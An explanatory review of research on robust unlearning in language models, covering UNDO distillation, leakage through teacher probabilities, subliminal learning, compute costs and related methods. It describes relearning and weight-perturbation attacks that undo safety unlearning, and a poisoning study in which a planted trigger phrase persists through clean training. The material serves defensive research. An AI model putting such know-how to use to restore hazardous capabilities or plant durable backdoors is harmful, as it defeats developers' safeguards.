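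Lee and colleagues think the capability leaks to the student when suppression is too weak. Measuring the teacher's accuracy may not reveal this leak. A teacher that always ranks the correct product second scores zero on multiplication, but the probabilities used to train the student still contain information about the correct product. A developer choosing a teacher should therefore check its full probabilities on hazardous text as well as its answers.

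In these tests, the method reduced labelling but not compute. The student trained for as many steps as the original model and also required the teacher's forward passes. Fabien Roger, co-author of the test that retrains a model on some facts and examines it on others, was surprised, having expected distillation to need about 10% of the pretraining compute. A co-author of the paper was also surprised and suggested two possible reasons. The original models may have been undertrained, which would make their pretraining compute look unusually low, or the distillation may have used the wrong temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the teacher's probabilities. Lee and colleagues reduced the compute by starting from a partly randomised student instead of a fresh one.

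### The hidden-filter objection

Roger also questioned whether the unlearned teacher does anything that an ordinary data filter could not. On Roger's account, RMU roughly trains a model to produce noise on text that looks harmful and otherwise behave like the original model. A student of such a teacher gets useless targets on harmful text and normal targets everywhere else, and a classifier could produce the same targets. The developer would label a small sample, train a classifier on it, and use the classifier to choose whether to skip each token, substitute noise or use the original model's probabilities. The unlearned model does the classifying and the teaching in one pass, which saves some compute, but Roger suspects there are better ways to save it, such as adding a small classification layer to the teacher.

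One of the researchers' replies is that they had to label less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. Roger answered that the classifier would need no more labels than that, because it would learn from the same small sample and label the rest automatically. Roger's argument is more convincing, since O'Brien and colleagues' filter already works in much the same way.

A second reply is that a developer can refine an unlearned model before distilling it, but can see a data filter's effect only after training a model on the filtered data. Repeated attempts were useful in the arithmetic tests, where each took ten training steps and a small change in learning rate had a large effect. With gradient difference, the model still scored 83% on multiplication and division at a learning rate of 0.000007, but scored 1.5% at 0.000008.

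Roger answered that unlearning is shallow, so a teacher that gives no help with weapons may still make informative predictions on the relevant pretraining text, and the student learns from those predictions. The developer would have to check the teacher on that text, and could check a classifier on it just as easily. This weakens the reply but doesn't quite defeat it, because tests of the teacher's behaviour can reveal a bad teacher early, even though a teacher that passes may still be bad.

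The paper also argues that a dangerous capability may come from combinations of harmless knowledge, which nobody could have picked out of the data in advance. Unlearning starts from the behaviour, after the capability has appeared. This could be an advantage, but only if unlearning reaches the harmless-looking sources of the capability as well as the examples in the forget set, which the experiments on Korean and arithmetic did not test.

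None of this counts against the finding that a fresh student is harder to retrain than its unlearned teacher. If Roger is right, a developer could get the same robustness from a classifier and the original model. A researcher could settle the question by distilling one student from an unlearned teacher and another from the original model with a classifier masking the hazardous tokens, using the same labelled sample for both, and then attacking the two students.

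### Leakage on harmless text

Addie Foote, one of the paper's authors, expects the classifier to do worse in that comparison, because a teacher that has never unlearned anything can reveal hazardous knowledge on text that no filter would remove. Foote gives the example of a company whose data centre in city Y is secret. A filter deletes every sentence that mentions that data centre, but leaves a harmless sentence saying that the company has a data centre in city Z.

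Ordinary training on that sentence teaches a model only about Z, because the target is the token that appears in the text. In distillation, the target is the teacher's whole distribution. A teacher that knows about both sites might give each city 45% at that point in the sentence. The student's loss is lowest when its probabilities match the teacher's, so it learns about both. A filter that reads only the text cannot detect this. A model trained on filtered data without a teacher doesn't have this problem.

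Preliminary tests combined filtering the text with distillation from a teacher that still had the capability. With simple children's stories, the student did well even on the removed material. The removed and kept stories were much alike, so the teacher's predictions on the kept stories revealed information about the removed ones. Filtering worked better in the language test, where English text rarely leads a model to predict Korean.

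Foote's argument favours an unlearned teacher only if unlearning also changes the predictions on harmless text. Roger doubts that RMU does this. If RMU makes the teacher produce noise on text classified as harmful and leaves its other predictions almost unchanged, the teacher will still assign a 45% probability to city Y. Roger was only about 60% confident of this, and the authors had not tested it. Another of their children's-story experiments suggests his worry is justified. They made a small teacher unlearn how to tell stories involving trees and distilled it into a small student, which was still vulnerable to relearning. They think filtering the data would have prevented this.

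Knowledge of hazardous biology probably leaks more like knowledge of the stories than like knowledge of Korean. Permitted papers on harmless viruses contain many sentences that could equally have been about dangerous ones, and the teacher's probabilities on each of those sentences may reveal hazardous knowledge.

In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) show that a teacher's probabilities can carry information about examples the student never sees. They had a small teacher network memorise random labels for random points, so that no pattern connected one label to another. They then trained a student on the teacher's probabilities for 60% of the points. On the other 40%, the student gave the teacher's label about 50% of the time, while a student trained only on the labels did so about 30% of the time, no better than guessing among the three possible labels.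 In some larger tests, the student recovered every memorised label it had not been shown.

The leak depended strongly on the temperature, $\tau$. If $z_k$ is the teacher's raw score for option $k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

A high temperature flattens the teacher's output distribution, which makes the probabilities of unlikely options easier to learn from. Behrens and Zdeborová also trained small transformers on modular addition. At a temperature of 10, students learned from less data and recovered more of what the teacher had memorised. At 0.1, where the teacher puts nearly all its probability on one answer, the student's results no longer depended on the teacher. A developer who raises the temperature to distil with less data could therefore also pass on more of what the teacher was meant to unlearn.

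### Subliminal learning

In the city example, the leak comes through a word that makes sense in its sentence. In 2025 Alex Cloud, who also co-led the research by Lee and colleagues, reported with other colleagues that traits can pass to a student through text with no visible connection to them, which they called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, they prompt the teacher to love owls and have it continue lists of numbers. They keep only the numbers and fine-tune a student on them. The student then tends to name the owl when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found this effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones.

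A theorem from the same work suggests why. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, summarise it: if teacher and student share their starting weights, a small step of training on any output of the teacher cannot move the student away from the teacher. For squared error the argument is short. Let $\Delta_T$ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, for some input. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. One gradient step of size $\eta$ to close that gap changes the student's weights by

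$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \|J\Delta_T\|^2 \geq 0$$

The input can be about anything, including numbers, but the argument requires both models to start from the same weights. Otherwise the gap between their outputs has little to do with $\Delta_T$, and the student's derivatives differ from the teacher's.

This is reassuring about fresh students, with one small exception. A "fresh" student that reused the original model's random starting weights would meet the theorem's condition. Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small image network, where the teacher and student started from the same random weights. The student learned to recognise handwritten digits by copying some of the teacher's unrelated outputs on images of pure noise. The theorem covers only one small step, so it does not show whether sharing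 starting weights would matter after a full pretraining run, but drawing new random weights takes no extra effort.

Brockers and colleagues found that even the image network does not need all its weights to match. Transfer still occurred when they gave the student new random hidden layers, as long as it had enough unrelated outputs to copy. But the student scored no better than chance when they randomised its final classifying layer. Although a fresh language model also starts with a random final layer, the comparison is limited because the image student never trained its classifying layer. A language model uses one final layer for every token, and distillation trains that layer throughout.

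Experiments on language models disagree about whether traits can cross between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) is one of the negative results. It used number lists from OLMo and Qwen models, and no animal preference passed in either direction. Other studies have found a small effect:

- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on a million number lists from a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student in a few percent, up from none.
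- Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared many small Pythia models. When teacher and student had the same base model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points, although the largest gain was 61 points.

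Preferences for animals are very different from weapons knowledge. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested skills instead. They trained a teacher model to count letters, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, and trained a student with the same base model on the answers. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, though direct training raised that model's accuracy to 80.9%.

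Their other task was to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, which no model could have seen in pretraining. The teacher explained 92% of the variance in those outputs. A student with the same base model explained 38% after training on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. A student trained only on the words the teacher chose explained none. Training on probabilities, as the distillation remedy does, therefore passed on a new skill that training on words alone did not.

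In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model and trains small matrices added to it. In their tests, the effect was strongest when those matrices were of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights, as distillation into a fresh student does. But Tang and colleagues produced the effect while training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so it does not require LoRA.

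Tang and colleagues found that when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its number lists, preferences passed between different base models, and students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage. This is more worrying for this remedy because the theorem's condition about starting weights seems to offer little protection here. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* treats such transfer as unsurprising when the student sees the teacher's full distribution.

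Tang and colleagues traced much of this transfer to the teacher's predictions of words related to its favourite animal. Even on text without animals, the biased teacher ranked such words among the ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as the unbiased model did. Excluding 43 tokens for animal names from the loss sharply reduced transfer, and nearly eliminated it between two Pythia models of different sizes. Most of the transfer between those models was therefore the same kind of leak as in the example of the two cities. A developer could try excluding hazardous terms in the same way, but such a short list could not cover a field like virology.

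The teachers in these studies openly displayed the trait they passed on, while an unlearned teacher has suppressed it, which should make transfer weaker. The students were also already trained, unlike a fresh student. Tang and colleagues found that a Pythia student taken from step 2,000 of its 143,000 pretraining steps acquired almost nothing from a fully trained teacher, while students from step 4,000 onwards did acquire the preference. A fresh student may therefore be hard to influence at first, but for most of a long distillation run it would be able to pick up whatever the teacher's probabilities reveal.

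## Measured trade-offs between compute and robustness with partly randomised students

Lee and colleagues needed as many training steps to distil into a randomly initialised student as to train the original model. To shorten the process, they started the student partway between the unlearned model and random weights, so that it kept some of what that model had learned. On small models, more randomisation made the student harder to retrain in the hazardous capability but made distillation take longer. A developer can therefore choose how much compute to spend on robustness. The one test on a released model was less encouraging, partly because the distillation was so short.

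### How UNDO works

Lee and colleagues call the method UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs:

1. Run an ordinary unlearning method on the original model. The result is the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher, shrink all the copy's weights and add random noise. The damaged copy is the student.
3. Train the student on unlabelled text to match the teacher's probabilities, until it has recovered most of the teacher's useful abilities.

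The student's starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ denotes the teacher's weights and $N$ denotes random weights like those that normally start a training run. The mixing coefficient $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the teacher to discard, and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise.

- At $\alpha = 0$, the student is identical to the teacher, so there is nothing to repair and the result is unlearning alone.
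- At $\alpha = 0.5$, every weight is half its former size, plus some noise.
- At $\alpha = 1$, nothing of the teacher remains. If $\beta$ is also 1, this is a fresh student.

Most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights. Lee and colleagues usually set $\beta$ to 0.1, so the random noise has a small effect. For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$, a weight of 0.08 and a random draw of −0.03 give a new weight of 0.04 − 0.0015 = 0.0385. Shrinking the weights without adding noise ($\beta = 0$) can also be effective.

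Shrinking the weights stops the model from working properly, even though it destroys no information and dividing them by $1-\alpha$ would recover the teacher exactly. In attention, for example, two weight matrices jointly determine how much each earlier token contributes, so halving both cuts the scores to about a quarter and spreads the model's attention much more evenly. Distillation then has to rebuild the model, and it rebuilds only what the student needs to match the teacher's outputs.

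The toy model with two weights shows how this could slow an attacker. The skill is $ab$, and the suppressed model has $a = 0$ and $b = 5$. Shrinking with $\alpha = 0.6$ reduces $b$ to 2. Because the teacher doesn't show the skill, distillation doesn't push $b$ back up. The attacker's first step then raises the skill to 0.04 instead of 0.25. However, if a permitted skill also depended on $b$, distillation would restore $b$, and the hazardous skill would again be easy to relearn.

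Distillation stops when the student reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained task, or after one pass through the pretraining data. The student can therefore lose some performance beyond what the teacher lost in unlearning. The arithmetic teacher had already fallen to 79.5% on addition and subtraction, so its student could stop at about 75.5%. The compute figures for UNDO are therefore for producing a somewhat weaker model.

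### Robustness at different levels of damage

Lee and colleagues tried eleven values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8 on the Korean and arithmetic test beds, using entropy maximisation to produce the teacher in both cases. They repeated each run with five random seeds and measured robustness recovered after the 500-step relearning attack.

For Korean, robustness rose roughly linearly with compute, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ noticeably slowed relearning. For arithmetic, robustness improved meaningfully only from about $\alpha = 0.55$. The difference may arise because addition and multiplication share more of the network than English and Korean do, so distillation restores more of what the unwanted skill depends on.

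At $\alpha = 0.6$, the student needed about 20% of the pretraining text in the arithmetic test and about 35% in the language test, so the higher threshold did not make arithmetic require more compute. The value of $\alpha$ measures damage, and the compute needed to repair a given amount of damage differs from model to model. A developer therefore could not simply copy a good value from someone else's experiment.

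The size of the noise, $\beta$, mattered much less. Lee and colleagues tested four values of $\beta$ at each of four values of $\alpha$ in the language setting. Noise helped when $\alpha$ was only 0.1, but at most other levels the choice of $\beta$ made little difference, and values of 0.05 to 0.5 typically did at least as well as 1. They also tried adding the noise in several rounds, with some distillation after each. Adding it all at once made distillation faster for the same robustness, though they did not test this thoroughly.

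### The compute needed to match a filtered model

The main result of Lee and colleagues' NeurIPS 2025 paper is that UNDO, at its strongest setting, matches the robustness of a filtered model with 60% to 80% of the compute.

Compute here means training steps, which leaves out the teacher's forward passes (a factor of 4/3 for a same-size student). The steps can also contain different amounts of text, so a better estimate is

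$$\text{compute share} = \frac{\text{UNDO steps}}{\text{filtered model's steps}} \times \frac{\text{sequences per UNDO step}}{\text{sequences per pretraining step}} \times \frac{4}{3}$$

A sequence is one stretch of text, and its maximum length is the same in both kinds of training. These results follow from the batch sizes in the paper's appendix if the whole range of 60% to 80% applies to each test.

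| Test | Sequences per pretraining step | Sequences per distillation step | Share in steps | Share in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 400 | 240 | 60–80% | 48–64% |
| Arithmetic | 360 | 360 | 60–80% | 80–107% |

The published range is probably too high for the language test and too low for arithmetic, where the upper end saves no compute.

The language figure also reflects an unusual mixture of text. Half of the student's training text was Korean, from which it learned only to spread its predictions evenly, while the filtered model trained only on English. Hazardous text would make up a tiny part of a real pretraining set, so a student trained on one would waste far less of its training.

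### Comparison with other methods on the small models

Lee and colleagues compared UNDO, at $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, with the three ordinary unlearning methods, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and two others:

- RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal representations of the unwanted capability during unlearning.
- UNDIAL uses distillation to unlearn, but without damaging the model's weights first.

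Each model was measured before any attack, after 40 steps of relearning and after 500. Gradient difference and entropy maximisation looked good at first but deteriorated quickly under attack. SAM and RepNoise also lost much of their effect in the stronger attacks. UNDO gave the best combination of retained ability and resistance to relearning at every attack strength, and it came closest to the filtered model.

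UNDIAL is a useful comparison because it uses distillation without first damaging the model's weights. Its weaker result fits the earlier finding that an original model trained to match a filtered model's outputs still relearns the removed capability quickly.

The methods did not use equal amounts of compute. Entropy maximisation alone took 100 steps in the language test and ten in the arithmetic test, while UNDO added distillation on a substantial part of the pretraining text. The comparison therefore shows that extra compute can improve robustness, but not that UNDO is the best way to use it. A developer with that much compute could also return to an earlier checkpoint or continue training on filtered data, but Lee and colleagues did not compare UNDO with either option.

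### The test on Gemma 2 2B

To test a more realistic hazard, Lee and colleagues tried to remove the biology and computer-security knowledge tested by WMDP from Gemma 2 2B. Even the unlearning step was difficult. The standard hazardous and harmless texts differ in many ways besides their subject, and the researchers suspect that most methods learned to tell the texts apart by those differences, which lowered the training loss without lowering the WMDP score much. They therefore had a Gemini model write questions and answers from both sets of texts to make the contrast clearer.

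After 90 steps of unlearning with either entropy maximisation or RMU, they shrank the weights by a quarter ($\alpha = 0.25$, $\beta = 0$) and distilled on 300 million tokens. They did not have Gemma's pretraining data, so they used a mix of 35% educational web pages, 35% Wikipedia and 29% synthetic conversations from other models, with some questions and answers about Wikipedia articles.

They then attacked each model in seven ways, at several learning rates, and reported the most successful attack on each. The attacks differed in text mixture, format and length. In some, the attacker shrank and perturbed the weights slightly, with $\alpha = 0.05$, before fine-tuning. RepNoise was much more vulnerable to this than to the other attacks. A method that resists ordinary fine-tuning can still fail if the attacker perturbs the weights first, so testing only one kind of attack may overstate its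 robustness.

UNDO slowed relearning for both unlearning methods and both subjects, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 points on average. Once Lee and colleagues accounted for that loss, UNDO had no clear lead. In biology, no other method was better on both resistance to relearning and general knowledge, but several offered a similar trade-off. In computer security, UNDO was only competitive with the other methods.

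The damage in this test was also much lighter than in the small models, because Gemma did not recover from more.

| $\alpha$ | MMLU score after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At $\alpha = 0.6$, the setting that did well on Korean and arithmetic, the repaired model scored at about chance level. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short distillation, which used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's pretraining, and perhaps to the narrower range of text. Including the teacher's forward passes, the distillation took about 0.02% of the compute needed for full retraining. The test is therefore weak evidence of how UNDO would perform with much more compute.

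The amount of distillation Gemma would need is very uncertain. If it needed the same share of its pretraining text as the small models did at $\alpha = 0.6$, distillation would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, or about 1,300 to 2,300 times as many as in the test. The actual runs took about seven hours on one H200 chip. At the same speed, runs of this length would take 9,000 to 16,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $47,000 to $82,000 at $5 an hour, which is a lot for an academic group but very little for a company that trains frontier models.

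The share could also be much smaller. Gemma trained on about 1,000 tokens per parameter, while the small language model trained on about 20. If the repair takes a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the language result implies 14 billion tokens for Gemma, or 0.7% of its pretraining text. This estimate is probably too low, since a heavily trained teacher has more ability for the student to recover. The two ways of scaling up the language result differ by a factor of 50, and only a larger experiment could show which is more accurate.

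### The dispute over the price

Fabien Roger, who had also questioned whether the unlearned teacher does more than a data filter, found the UNDO results underwhelming. Roger had hoped that 1% of pretraining compute might be enough for almost all of a filtered model's robustness. In the experiments, reaching even half of that robustness took about 30% of the pretraining steps, which is about 24% of the compute for Korean and 40% for arithmetic after accounting for the teacher's passes and the different batch sizes.

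Roger argued that if distilling into a partly randomised student takes 50% of the compute of full retraining, a developer would do better to distil into a fresh student. The partial version would not save much compute, would be less robust than full retraining, and would add risk to an operation that already takes a lot of compute. This objection is strongest for a developer who needs one repaired model and already has a trusted way to make it. It is weaker if distilling into a fresh student takes 133% of the compute of full retraining, as it does for a same-size student trained on all the original tokens.

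The researchers replied that their attack was very strong, since it brought even the filtered arithmetic model to about 50% accuracy. This is a fair point about how hard the students were to retrain in absolute terms, but robustness recovered compares three models under the same attack, so a gentler attack would not necessarily raise the percentage. Roger agreed that the measure understates the method's value, and expected UNDO to help against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) even at 1% of pretraining compute. The paper has no experiment at that budget. The nearest is the Gemma test, at about 0.02%, where the extra resistance came with a clear loss of general knowledge.

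Another reply was that nobody had tuned the distillation for speed. Addie Foote, who ran the WMDP experiments, regards the percentages as a way to compare noise levels rather than as fixed compute requirements, since AI companies may have faster techniques. Foote also suggested distilling into a damaged copy of a smaller model. By the standard estimate, training a student a quarter of the full size takes about 44% as much compute per token as training a full-size one, including the teacher's passes. The smaller model would probably need unlearning first, because it might otherwise retain the hazardous capability in latent form.

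Roger later accepted that UNDO could be useful as a trial run. A developer could spend 10% of the compute on a partly randomised student to see whether the approach works before committing to a full distillation. This could prevent failures that waste a lot of compute, especially if the unlearned teacher reveals more than is apparent from its answers. In the arithmetic experiments, however, partly randomised students gained little robustness below $\alpha = 0.55$, so a trial with too little damage could have led a developer to abandon a method that works at higher settings.

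*bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a personal essay by one of the paper's authors, is more pessimistic. It argues that unlearning that is robust and takes little compute is probably impossible for ordinary neural networks, because training produces weights that support many behaviours at once. Removing one capability therefore means rebuilding much of what the others use. On this view, robust removal requires enough damage to the weights, but that damage doesn't guarantee it. The amount required depends on the model's size, the length of its training and the capability. The essay offers this as intuition, without a formal argument, and makes an exception for models that are sparse and fully interpretable.

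### Damaging only selected weights

UNDO shrinks every weight by the same proportion, including those that have nothing to do with the hazard. Roger guessed that a developer could get nearly perfect robustness for 1% of pretraining compute by choosing more carefully where to add noise. Others in the same discussion suggested using interpretability research, which studies what individual parts of a network do, to find the weights that contribute most to the hazardous behaviour. Even an imperfect choice, if it were better than random, could damage that behaviour just as much with less damage to everything else.

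Damaging fewer weights could save compute only by shortening the distillation that repairs the student. Even if the developer damaged only 5% of the weights, each distillation step would still run the whole teacher and the whole student, so the compute per token would hardly change.

Whether this is possible depends on how the model stores the capability. One of the researchers distinguished how broad a capability is from how entangled it is with others. Recalling a particular fact may depend on a small part of the network, which makes it a good target. Deception would be much harder to target because it combines several abilities that the model also uses for legitimate purposes, such as keeping track of the truth and working out what someone else believes. Knowledge of biological weapons probably lies in between, because it includes many separate facts but also laboratory skills and general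 biology that a developer would want to keep.

It is also hard to prove that the targeting worked. If it misses some of the relevant weights, the model may behave well and still relearn the hazardous capability quickly, as models do after ordinary unlearning. Lee and colleagues left targeted damage and pruning (deleting weights) for future work.

The essay's argument doesn't rule out targeted damage. If removal takes more compute when more of the network has to change, a narrow capability that depends on few weights might still take little compute to remove. UNDO's measured curve doesn't settle this, because it covers only damage spread over the whole model.

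### A cheaper method that discards the damaged copy

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, also shrink a model and then repair it, but they use the repaired copy only to work out what the model should predict. Their method, SHIFT, is meant for material that a model learned in fine-tuning. Let $\theta_0$ be the fine-tuned weights and $\theta_b$ the weights before fine-tuning. The method first computes

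$$\Pi(\theta_0) = \text{Heal}_k\big(\theta_0 - \rho(\theta_0 - \theta_b)\big)$$

This moves the model a fraction $\rho$ of the way towards its earlier weights, then trains it for $k$ steps on the retain set. The retraining restores what the retain set supports, so the remaining change should mostly concern the forget set. If predictions changed linearly with the weights and the retraining ran to completion, the result would lie exactly a fraction $\rho$ of the way to a model that had never trained on the forget set. Dividing the change in predictions by $\rho$ would then give that model's predictions without training it.

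SHIFT distils those estimated predictions into the current model, on the forget set only. A second loss term preserves the model's predictions on retained data. SHIFT then repeats the process from the updated model, for four rounds in total.

Luong and Chen checked the estimate on Llama 3.2 1B with $\rho = 0.5$ and $k = 32$, using the TOFU benchmark of invented authors. The estimate recovered about 80% of the true difference between the fine-tuned and retrained models on the forget set. It also changed predictions about authors the model had never seen, so they discard the repaired copy. Across all their TOFU settings, SHIFT's results were on average 3.7 times closer to the retrained model's than those of the next-best method, and they report that SHIFT stayed close to the retrained model under relearning attacks.

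The method takes far less compute than UNDO because it needs no long distillation run, but there are two reasons to doubt that it would remove a hazardous capability from a released model. Like rewinding, it needs weights from before the model learned the material. Its student also starts from the original model's weights, as did the student that relearned quickly in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

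### Going beyond a filtered model's robustness

UNDO's results use the filtered model as the standard, so a robustness recovered of 1 means matching that model, and higher values are possible. In the discussion of the paper, Roger proposed using unlearning losses during pretraining, and another participant recalled that this damages a model's general abilities. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested a version of the idea in *DETER* and found that the damage can be small.

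They trained models with 113 million to about 1 billion parameters and tried to remove knowledge of medicine. A filter removed the documents most related to medicine, which contained 20% of the tokens. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the rest, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker had to train each model on to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

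| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

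At the largest size, suppression made the attack about 20 times as long as filtering alone did, and the model's loss on general text was only 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's. The advantage grew with model size. The protection was still slight in absolute terms, because an attack of 2.09 million tokens is less than a hundredth of the length of O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack. On medical question sets, the suppressed models ended up level with the token-filtered ones.

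The timing results are the most interesting for a developer repairing an existing model. Glarou and Jaggi found that, for the same number of suppression steps, starting suppression 60% of the way through training made models harder to retrain than starting at the beginning. At 521 million parameters, the early start gave about 85% of the late start's benefit and did less harm to general knowledge and biology. A developer could try adding suppression steps after rewinding to a checkpoint, or while distilling an UNDO student. Both would be new experiments, because Glarou and Jaggi's models trained on filtered text before suppression began, whereas hazardous text has already shaped the starting weights of a rewound or partly randomised model.

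## Experiments on continuing to train a released model

UNDO damages a model's weights and then repairs them. Continued pretraining on filtered text skips the damage step and needs no old checkpoint or second model, but it removes very little hazardous knowledge in the available measurements.

Two methods from 2026 remove the hazardous knowledge more actively. Exclusive Unlearning makes a model forget everything outside one chosen field. REX directs hazardous text to new parts of the network, which the developer then deletes.

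### Why filtered text removes little

Training changes a model in response to its errors on the text it processes. Text that never mentions virology produces no errors about virology, so training on it does not push the model to forget the subject.

Linear regression is the simplest case. Suppose a model with weights $w$ predicts $x \cdot w$ for an input $x$, and the developer trains it further on retained examples $(x_i, y_i)$. The gradient of half the squared error is

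$$\nabla L(w) = \sum_i (x_i \cdot w - y_i)\,x_i$$

The finished model already predicts these examples well, so the terms in brackets are close to zero and the weights hardly move. Any movement is a combination of the retained inputs, so it can't change the part of $w$ at right angles to all of them. If the hazardous examples depend only on that part, the model's predictions on them don't change. *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (2024) analyses linear regression and finds that fine-tuning on retained data gives the best possible accuracy on that data but doesn't fully unlearn the forget set. This holds whether or not the two sets share features.

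A language model never predicts text perfectly, so its weights keep moving, and different subjects share many of the same weights. Old knowledge can therefore fade through interference. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, analyse this in a small memory network that links subjects to answers. It represents each subject by a vector $k$, its key. While the network trains on $n$ new facts, its internal representation $h_a$ of an old fact changes at the rate

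$$\dot h_a = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (k_b^\top k_a)\,\delta_b$$

Here $\delta_b$ is the error signal from new fact $b$, and $k_b^\top k_a$ measures how similar the two keys are. A new fact disturbs an old one only to the extent that their keys overlap, so training on text about football would probably have little effect on the model's knowledge of virology. Training on papers about harmless viruses would interfere more, but those papers also draw on much of the knowledge that virology depends on.

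Training on general text is also close to replay, the standard protection against forgetting, in which researchers mix some of a model's pretraining data into later training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replay greatly reduces forgetting, and that text generated by the model works just as well. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), a replay share of only 10% preserved a substantial amount of pretraining knowledge. Replay worked better when it covered a wide range of facts, so filtered text may protect knowledge of virology somewhat less than other knowledge.

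Many training recipes also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and would eventually erase unused knowledge. This shrinkage is very slow at the low learning rates typical of further training. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a common weight decay setting of 0.1, each step shrinks the weights by one part in a million, or about 1% over 10,000 steps.

Training a model on text that contradicts a rule or fact works much better than leaving the rule or fact out of the training text, at least in pretraining. Li and Sreedhar removed a pronoun rule from a small model by reversing the evidence for it, and they did the same with the rule that "an" comes before a vowel. When they reversed half of the examples of the "an" rule in the training text, the model's accuracy on it averaged 67%, and when they reversed all of them, accuracy was zero. But a developer who trained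 a finished model on false virology would be using a form of unlearning, training on wrong answers, that Deeb and Roger's attack largely undid.

### How much knowledge fades

The most direct measurement on released models is a control experiment in Jin and colleagues' study of REX. They fine-tuned three unmodified models on 250 million tokens of instruction data with the life-science parts removed. WMDP biology scores went from 83.2% to 84.0% for Qwen3.5, from 83.4% to 84.5% for Intern-S2, and from 78.9% to 78.8% for Gemma 4. Further training without life-science data therefore removed essentially no knowledge that the benchmark could detect. The runs were short compared with pretraining and used instructions instead of web text, so a much longer run might remove more.

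*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes a longer test, though of a planted behaviour rather than knowledge. The researchers resumed pretraining Pythia 6.9B from its halfway point and taught it to switch language whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Once it did so almost every time, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, about 1.2% of Pythia's full pretraining. The behaviour weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into training. A behaviour that faded faster at first could be the stronger one after 3,000 steps. They tried only three mixtures and did not test how quickly the behaviour would return.

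A model can retain much of what it learned even after it stops giving the right answers. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model learned invented facts through twenty successive rounds of weight updates. Some of the facts then failed every accuracy check, but their original statements kept a median of 69% of the log-probability they had gained when the model learned them. About two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later, which suggests that newer facts were interfering with older ones.

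This kind of forgetting can also reverse. Palit and colleagues pretrained a small transformer on two groups of invented biographies, then trained it on new biographies whose answers resembled those of only one group. Recall of the other group collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on the new biographies alone, and then slowly declined. The collapse came from a shift that moved all the old representations in the same direction, which kept the model from recalling the facts but left the differences between their representations mostly intact. Once the model had learned the new facts, further training undid much of the shift. The slow decline came from changes specific to each fact, and only this part of the forgetting lasted. A developer who tested a model during such a collapse could conclude that the hazardous knowledge was gone, even though more training on unrelated text would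 bring some of it back.

### How quickly faded knowledge returns

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, measured how much more easily a model relearns a partly forgotten fact than it learns one it never knew. The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B and invented facts. For each fact, one version of the model learned the correct answer, one saw the same names and answers without the link between them, and one learned a wrong answer. All three then trained on about 3,000 new facts without repeating the old ones.

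After 100 steps, when forgetting was deepest, Zhou retaught the original facts. The version that had once known them needed about 0.69 fewer steps than the version that had only seen the names and answers. A new fact took 3.7 to 4.0 steps, so the earlier learning saved about 18% of the steps. Having learned a wrong answer gave no head start, so the saving came from the particular fact and not from familiarity with the question. The saving stayed about the same between steps 50 and 250, while performance on the old facts fell and partly recovered, so performance was a poor guide to how much of the earlier learning remained.

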